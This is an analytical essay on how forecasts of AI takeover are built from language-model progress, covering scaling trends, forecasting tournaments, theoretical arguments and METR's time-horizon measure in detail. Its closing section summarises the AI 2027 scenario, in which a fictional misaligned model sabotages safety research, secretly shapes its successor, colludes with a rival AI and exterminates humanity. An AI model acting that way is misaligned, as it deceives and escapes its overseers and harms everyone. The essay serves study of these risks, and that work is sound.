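# Forecasting AI takeover from language-model progress: the method and its critics

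## How forecasts of AI takeover are made

A forecast of AI takeover is an estimate of whether, and sometimes when, AI systems will gain decisive power over human affairs. Many of the best-known recent forecasts share a method. Forecasters measure how fast large language models are improving, extend the trend to systems that can do AI research or plan over long periods, and infer that such systems could escape human control. Critics mostly accept the measurements but dispute how much can be inferred from them.

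A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and the training adjusts the model's numbers to make successful behaviour more likely. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

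An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, defines agents as systems that make plans, adapt as uncertain outcomes come in, and work with little or no human oversight.

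Scaling means using more computing power (compute), more data and larger models in training. It appeals to forecasters because its effects have been regular. As compute $C$ has grown, a model's prediction error, or loss, has fallen roughly as $L = aC^{-\alpha}$, where researchers fit the constants $a$ and $\alpha$ to past training runs. Each doubling of compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also acknowledge that the relation between loss and general intelligence is unclear. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the human authors directed and checked it.

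A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models over time. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, accuracy rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, close to the expert level of about 90%. Once scores reach the ceiling, a test can no longer track progress, and researchers switch to harder tests. Forecasters now rely heavily on the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human.

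*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems end up with decisive power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, even if no AI gains it. An incident in which people lose control of a system is therefore not necessarily a small-scale takeover.

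### The chain of inference

The route from language-model progress to takeover has five links:

1. Benchmark scores are rising.
2. The trend continues.
3. AI automates AI research, which speeds up progress.
4. The result is superhuman across domains, well beyond coding and AI research.
5. Such systems can take control, and do.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, sets out the first three steps of the argument. Agents are improving rapidly at software and machine-learning tasks. If recent trends hold, they may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Some economic models predict that automated research would then compress many years of progress into months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, continues from there and reaches superintelligence before 2030.

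Each uncertain step in a five-step chain like this lowers the probability of the whole. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33%. At 95% per step, the figure is about 77%. This calculation is crude and covers only this route to takeover, but it shows how two people can differ modestly at every step and still reach very different forecasts.

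Nobody seriously disputes that benchmark scores have risen, but critics of the first link question what the scores measure. Sarma and colleagues list three documented problems: test questions leak into training data, models learn shortcuts that raise a score without the skill behind it, and developers who aim at a benchmark can improve the score more than the ability.

Even if the measurements are sound, the trend may not stay exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's own data with a model that separates base capabilities from reasoning capabilities. It presents this model as an alternative to the exponential reading and states that it is not a rebuttal. Forecasters with short timelines also consider a slowdown possible. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, allows for a significant chance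 that growth will slow soon as chip production, investment or energy runs short.

Automating research takes more than automating coding. The AI Futures Project separates coding from what it calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In its model, even a company with unlimited automated programmers has to wait for the compute to run its experiments. Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a divided field in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop. Some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

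Forecasters then extrapolate from skill at AI research to skill at everything else, a step they have modelled in little detail. A system that is superhuman at improving neural networks may not be superhuman at persuasion, logistics or strategy. The AI Futures Project describes its own translation from research ability to general ability as very rough. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI capabilities may stay jagged, exceptional in some domains and weak in others.

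The fifth link contains two claims, that the systems could take control and that they would. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades existing experiments on their validity and finds loss-of-control scenarios weakly plausible. It warns that this finding reflects how immature the tests are and does not show that the risk is low. Better tests will help only partly because, according to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down. Before then, researchers can study only precursors, and they disagree about what those precursors predict.

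Defenders of the inference reply that scaling may produce general planning ability, meaning the ability to form, carry out and revise long plans in domains unlike those used in training. If it does, rising scores on coding tasks reflect a broader ability, and the step from AI research to other domains is much smaller than it looks. This would strengthen several links in the inference at once. The review by Sarma and colleagues describes this view as one side of the central disagreement in the field. One camp holds that current architectures are learning something general about intelligence. The other, whose prominent members include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, holds that language models lack world models and the capacity to plan, and that scale will not supply them. Even if scaling did produce general planning ability, half of the fifth link would remain unsupported, because a system able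 to take control might not try to.

### Do most forecasts start from language models?

Many forecasts of AI takeover extrapolate from language models, but no count shows that most do. The closest substitute is an estimate by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in essentially all domains. Byrnes rejects that view himself, and his guess is about people, not forecasts. Forecasts look more varied when sorted by method, as in a review by Sarma and colleagues that covers trend extrapolation, compute-based models, surveys and crowd forecasts. Theoretical arguments, which seldom include a date, should be added to that list.

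In trend extrapolation, as critics describe it, the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements and reads future values off it. The AI Futures Project starts from METR's time horizons for coding, guesses what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and finds when the curve reaches it. It then adjusts for slower growth in inputs and for AI's own contribution to research. In defence of the method, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that quantitative extrapolation has probably had a better record than intuition alone.

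Compute-based models instead grew out of forecasts made before modern language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain and predicted human-level AI for 2010, which he later changed to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s.

The most influential model of this kind is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to *train* something comparable to a brain, and expressed the answer as a probability distribution, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. The other half of the model projects what the largest training run can muster in year $t$:

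$$E(t) = S(t) \times H(t) \times A(t)$$

Here $S$ is the money someone is willing to spend, $H$ is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. The chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) is within reach by year $t$ is the share of the distribution that lies below $E(t)$. Cotra's median estimate was 2050.

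Spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency all grow exponentially, so modest changes in their growth rates move the date by decades. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median moved to around 2090 when the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament kept Cotra's distribution but used their participants' views on these three factors. But compute and algorithms improved faster than the model's users had expected. Cotra's median came down to 2040 in 2022, and later analysts who put updated trends into such models got dates around 2030. All of these estimates rest on the assumption that a brain's worth of training compute is enough for human-level AI.

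Biological anchors is now mostly of historical interest. Cotra, its author, works at METR and forecasts from time horizons instead. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that predictions about software engineering made on 14 January that year felt much too conservative within weeks.

Surveys and crowd forecasts collect opinions, regardless of the respondents' reasons for them. The table compares some of their medians with those from Cotra's model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, though the forecasting platform Metaculus uses its own, less demanding criteria.

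| Forecast | Made in | What arrives | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Biological anchors, Cotra's update | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters' inputs | 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2090 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2022 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 |
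| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus | 2020 | AGI, by the platform's criteria | about 2070 |
| Metaculus | early 2026 | AGI, by the platform's criteria | about 2033 |

The two answers from 2023 are 69 years apart even though they come from the same survey, which shows how much wording matters. Language models also affect these figures indirectly. Sarma and colleagues observe that timelines on prediction markets often shorten right after a major model release. Every date in the table is for capable AI rather than takeover, so all of them leave out the fifth link.

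### The 2022 tournament

Probabilities for the final outcome are rarer. The most careful attempt to collect them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other catastrophic risks, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants exchanged arguments and could earn bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

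*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which the institute published with the report in 2023, gave the median forecasts for all causes combined. Experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. The superforecasters' median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was 2.13%.

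*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that neither side materially moved the other through discussion. In a follow-up with 22 participants, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately paired people who disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

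These numbers may be unreliable. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a companion survey, members of the public who answered in odds gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages, and nobody had checked how much the format affects experts' answers. Extinction forecasts are also a poor measure of takeover risk, because a takeover could leave humans alive. Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters with a strong record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom The Irish Times interviewed in 2026, concludes that we can learn little about the world from predictions that vary so much.

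Véliz has a point about extinction probabilities, but short-run forecasts can be scored. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. These results are decent support for the second link over two or three years, but not for the fifth. Accuracy on the resolved questions had essentially no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

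### Arguments from theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned of AI takeover long before modern language models existed. Byrnes recounts a scenario from that period in which a small team builds a program that runs on very little hardware and improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or weeks. Humanity dies as the program pursues goals that humans would find bizarre and pointless.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an argument for expecting AI takeover that does not depend on a timetable or a growth curve. They argue that training rewards a system's behaviour but leaves it with inner goals that nobody chose. A system much more intelligent than humans could achieve almost any such goals better with more resources and without human interference, and they argue that humans would lose the resulting conflict. A plateau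 in benchmark scores would therefore postpone the danger without weakening the argument, and a steep rise does little to confirm it. The disputed questions are whether training produces goals so different from what developers intended, and whether people could notice and correct them in time.

Byrnes also expects takeover, but in *Foom & Doom 1* the danger comes from a future kind of AI that learns as the human brain does, rather than from language models. Byrnes's evidence that such an AI is possible is the cortex, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, yet copies of it invented farming, science and rockets. Once researchers find the algorithm, Byrnes guesses, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system, and going from the first impressive version to superintelligence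 would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same step. Governments that watch large data centres would have little warning. Byrnes thinks this is "probably 5–25 years" away, but has little confidence in the figure.

The obvious objection is that if such a profitable algorithm existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but cites wheels on suitcases as an example. His more serious answer is the cortex, which shows that a very efficient general learner is possible. However, the cortex is weak evidence about how soon anyone will build such a learner or how much compute the first crude version will need.

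Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenged that last point in a reply to Byrnes. Greenblatt expects new technology to appear in a bad version before a good one, and compute to drive progress under any paradigm, so that the approach to superintelligence takes months or years and gives some warning. Greenblatt put the chance of a small team going from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks at about 3%. The two disagree less about language models than Byrnes's 95% suggests. Greenblatt wrote that the view does not depend on language models scaling to superintelligence, and put the chance that they do at perhaps 30%. Greenblatt gave a higher chance, about 65% if AGI arrives before 2035, that they are the key paradigm in automating AI research.

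### Which forecasts the critique reaches

The critique weakens the case for near-term dates, because without the second or third link there is little reason to expect superintelligence before 2030. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* makes a similar objection. METR's naive extrapolation predicts that AI will handle month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. The post argues that this implies human-level AI by 2040 or somewhat before, too late for the schedule in *AI 2027*, and the writer's own median for human-level AI falls in the same period. Redwood Research exists because its staff take loss of control seriously, yet its post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also puts the chance of powerful AI on Anthropic's schedule at only about 6%.

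Belief that takeover is possible depends much less on the curves of language-model progress. The experts in the tournament had already given their 3% estimate when forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The worried forecasters and the sceptics expected roughly the same developments over the next few years but disagreed about what would follow.

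Forecasts of AI risk depend partly on when advanced AI is expected to arrive. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 when asked to suppose that AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070. Good evidence that language models will stall should therefore somewhat lower a forecaster's probability of takeover this century, and greatly lower their probability of takeover by 2030. Byrnes would have no reason to change either estimate, because he already expects the stall.

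## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

Many forecasts that put superintelligence before 2030 start from METR's time-horizon measurement. *Against the METR graph*, in the AI publication Transformer, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's scale runs from questions that take a skilled human a second to projects that take days, so models from 2019 and 2026 both fit on it. METR places each model at the task length where it succeeds half the time.

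### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a professional between 1 and 30 seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench that take eight hours each. In a typical task of about an hour, the programmer writes a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. A program scores every task.

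METR then hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length, $t$, is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than the ordinary mean would. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

METR ran each model as an agent about eight times on each task and scored each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it set the pass mark at roughly the level its human testers reached.

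The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer, to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$. The fitting procedure picks the two numbers $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off with length. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate, in a form that METR published in March 2026:

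$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the 80% horizon, the bracket equals 1/4. If $\beta$ is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of the models in the original paper. If $\beta$ is 0.6, it is a tenth. A model with a low $\beta$ sometimes completes very long tasks but also fails some short ones.

A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

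### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, from April 2025. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date, the points lay close to a straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

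METR also checked whether the trend held only for tidy tasks. It rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This gives mild support for extrapolating the trend, but the support is limited because even the messier half consisted of self-contained tasks that a program could score.

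In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the recent one got shorter.

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The speed-up does not depend on the new tasks, though, since version 1.0 already showed a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024.

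*METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, which means roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent gains to AI companies quickly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and argues that they cannot keep expanding it so fast once it takes up a large share of their compute. A reader replied that the 80% horizon already looked less dramatic. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was on the trend line for earlier models, while its 50% horizon was well above the trend.

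### From five hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with such a horizon might pick up the context of a job as a person does. Their central estimate was that AI would reach this horizon in mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

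Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, shows how the arithmetic works. METR first measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 4.82 hours. The number of doublings from there to a working month is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{4.82} \approx 5.1$$

This takes about 36 months, until late 2028, if the doubling time is seven months, or about 18 months, until spring 2027, if it is 3.5 months. The 95% confidence interval around the measurement ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the calculation can start from either end of that range.

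| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 7 months each | At 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 49 minutes | 6.5 | 46 months | 23 months |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 5.1 | 36 months | 18 months |
| 20 hours 25 minutes | 3.0 | 21 months | 11 months |

An elevenfold uncertainty about what the model can do today therefore moves the date by about one year at the fast rate and two years at the slow rate. These figures assume that growth stays exponential, but some forecasters assume superexponential growth instead.

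### How firm the numbers are

METR gets its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the horizon thousands of times on random resamples of its tasks and reporting the range that holds 95% of the results. A wide interval means that a slightly different choice of tasks could have produced a very different horizon. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he could not tell whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In version 1.1, METR estimated it at 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

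In April 2026 the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap. Lawrence Chan of METR replied that this makes the measurement look worse than it is, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and all the models are tested on the same ones. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together, so METR can be fairly sure that one model beats another, and fairly sure of the trend's slope, without knowing exactly how long either model's horizon is.

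That defence is weaker for the most recent part of the line. In 2025 the best models' horizons rose through the range between one and four hours, where version 1.0 had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all of the tasks between two and four hours. There were only about six of these, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that if the estimates for the rest are too long or too short as a group, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

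#### The curve

METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Another fault of the logistic curve is that better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops below 50% only at longer task lengths. The same change to the data almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

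METR tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve, and the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to this choice, varied by a factor of about 1.5. That matters a good deal when comparing two new models but hardly affects the long-run trend, because a factor of 1.5 is little more than half a doubling, and the rise from two seconds to 110 minutes is nearly 12 doublings.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are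 tenfold increases.

Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from this flat stretch. METR's re-run of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, gave a horizon of about six minutes, so the fast trend begins inside it. The growth during 2025 cannot have the same cause, because all of it was above the flat stretch. In version 1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling time of under four months.

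#### The humans

Every horizon is relative to the people METR timed, who were contractors new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. By that ratio, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes corresponds to 16 to 58 minutes of work by someone who already knows the project.

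The timings are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than METR estimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

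Some critics think METR's figures are too low. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that humans fail long tasks too, and proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This measure doubles every 1.9 months and suggests human-level horizons in 2026 or 2027. The title of a related post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how large its estimates can be. In the discussion there, the proposal's author reports that the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated humans did about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks. The author adds that the projected date of human-level horizons would move only from early to late 2026, but a measure that can change this much with one assumption about contractors' motivation is a poor basis for a date.

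#### The choice of tasks

AI companies train their models heavily on coding and cybersecurity, and METR has published descriptions of many of its tasks, so training could inflate horizons as it can other benchmark scores. When METR left out the tasks whose full text is public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the measured horizon.

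METR's measure could overestimate real-world ability even if nobody trains on the test. Kwa observed that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies build for themselves, which is hard.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially there too, so the trend is not just a product of training on code. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

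### What a time horizon does not mean

Kwa wrote the January note because readers were overstating how precise the measurements are and what follows from them. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human five hours, but readers most commonly misread it as meaning that the model can work alone for five hours. An agent that succeeds at such a task usually finishes much faster than the human.

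An employer cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

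In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the graph mainly on grounds of reliability, since success half the time is a low bar. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. Nobody has measured those horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

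The measure's meaning becomes less clear as the horizon gets longer. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with none. METR cannot answer this from its data because it has no tasks in which an agent deals with a human over many exchanges. This affects the takeover argument because a system that seized power would have to handle people who react to it.

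Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by the straight-line extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030. He considers these more important than the horizon of any particular model. Many forecasts depend on faster progress. A one-month horizon in 2027 would require the faster rate seen since 2024 to continue, and that rate is estimated from fewer models and from the part of the task suite with the fewest tasks.

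### Running out of tasks

By early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the best models could not do, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus, who gives the new model's horizon as 16 hours, replied that METR lacked hard enough tasks only for measuring the 50% horizon, and that the same tasks were still hard enough to measure the 80% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours and argues that AI succeeds only at much shorter tasks in real work inside AI companies.

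The obvious remedy is longer tasks, and the April post asked why METR had not simply paid for them. METR staff answered that money is only part of the problem. Timing humans on the existing tasks had taken several researcher-years, and the work gets harder as tasks get longer. Few real jobs of more than 16 hours are self-contained, so longer tasks also tend to be less realistic. METR and the research group Epoch AI built one set of longer tasks, MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate an existing program. Models had partly saturated MirrorCode before it was finished. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch believes would take a human engineer weeks.

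*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating how long a task takes humans without timing them. It infers the task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, then converts that difficulty into human time by comparison with tasks that people have already done. This costs far less than timing people, but it works only as well as the conversion. The conversion may be unreliable in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a method that uses only the models' results would rate a 3-minute task and a 25-minute task about equally hard.

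METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It kept the time horizon but added a second method of modelling the results. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did less well on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. These are only two tasks, but designing a useful evaluation is much closer than fixing a bug to the research taste that the third link requires.

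## The AI 2027 scenario and its timeline models

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of an AI takeover and the best-known forecast built on METR's time horizons. It describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, co-wrote the timelines model behind the story, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

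The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their mode, or most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because a long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode.

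### The story

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 a month later, and the rivalry between the US and China over AI intensifies.

In the scenario, Agent-3 automates coding in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become bottlenecks. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research as a whole. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

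Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Its training rewarded it for succeeding at hard tasks and appearing honest, but nobody could tell whether it was actually honest outside a narrow range of checkable work. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to keep using it.

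In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials, far surpasses humans in every field and directs a fast-growing economy of robot factories. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree to build a joint successor, and both governments mistake the agreement for a peace deal. In mid-2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

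In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers cut off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, catch the copies telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. They replace it with a less capable model that reasons in readable English, and humans stay in control.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
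| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
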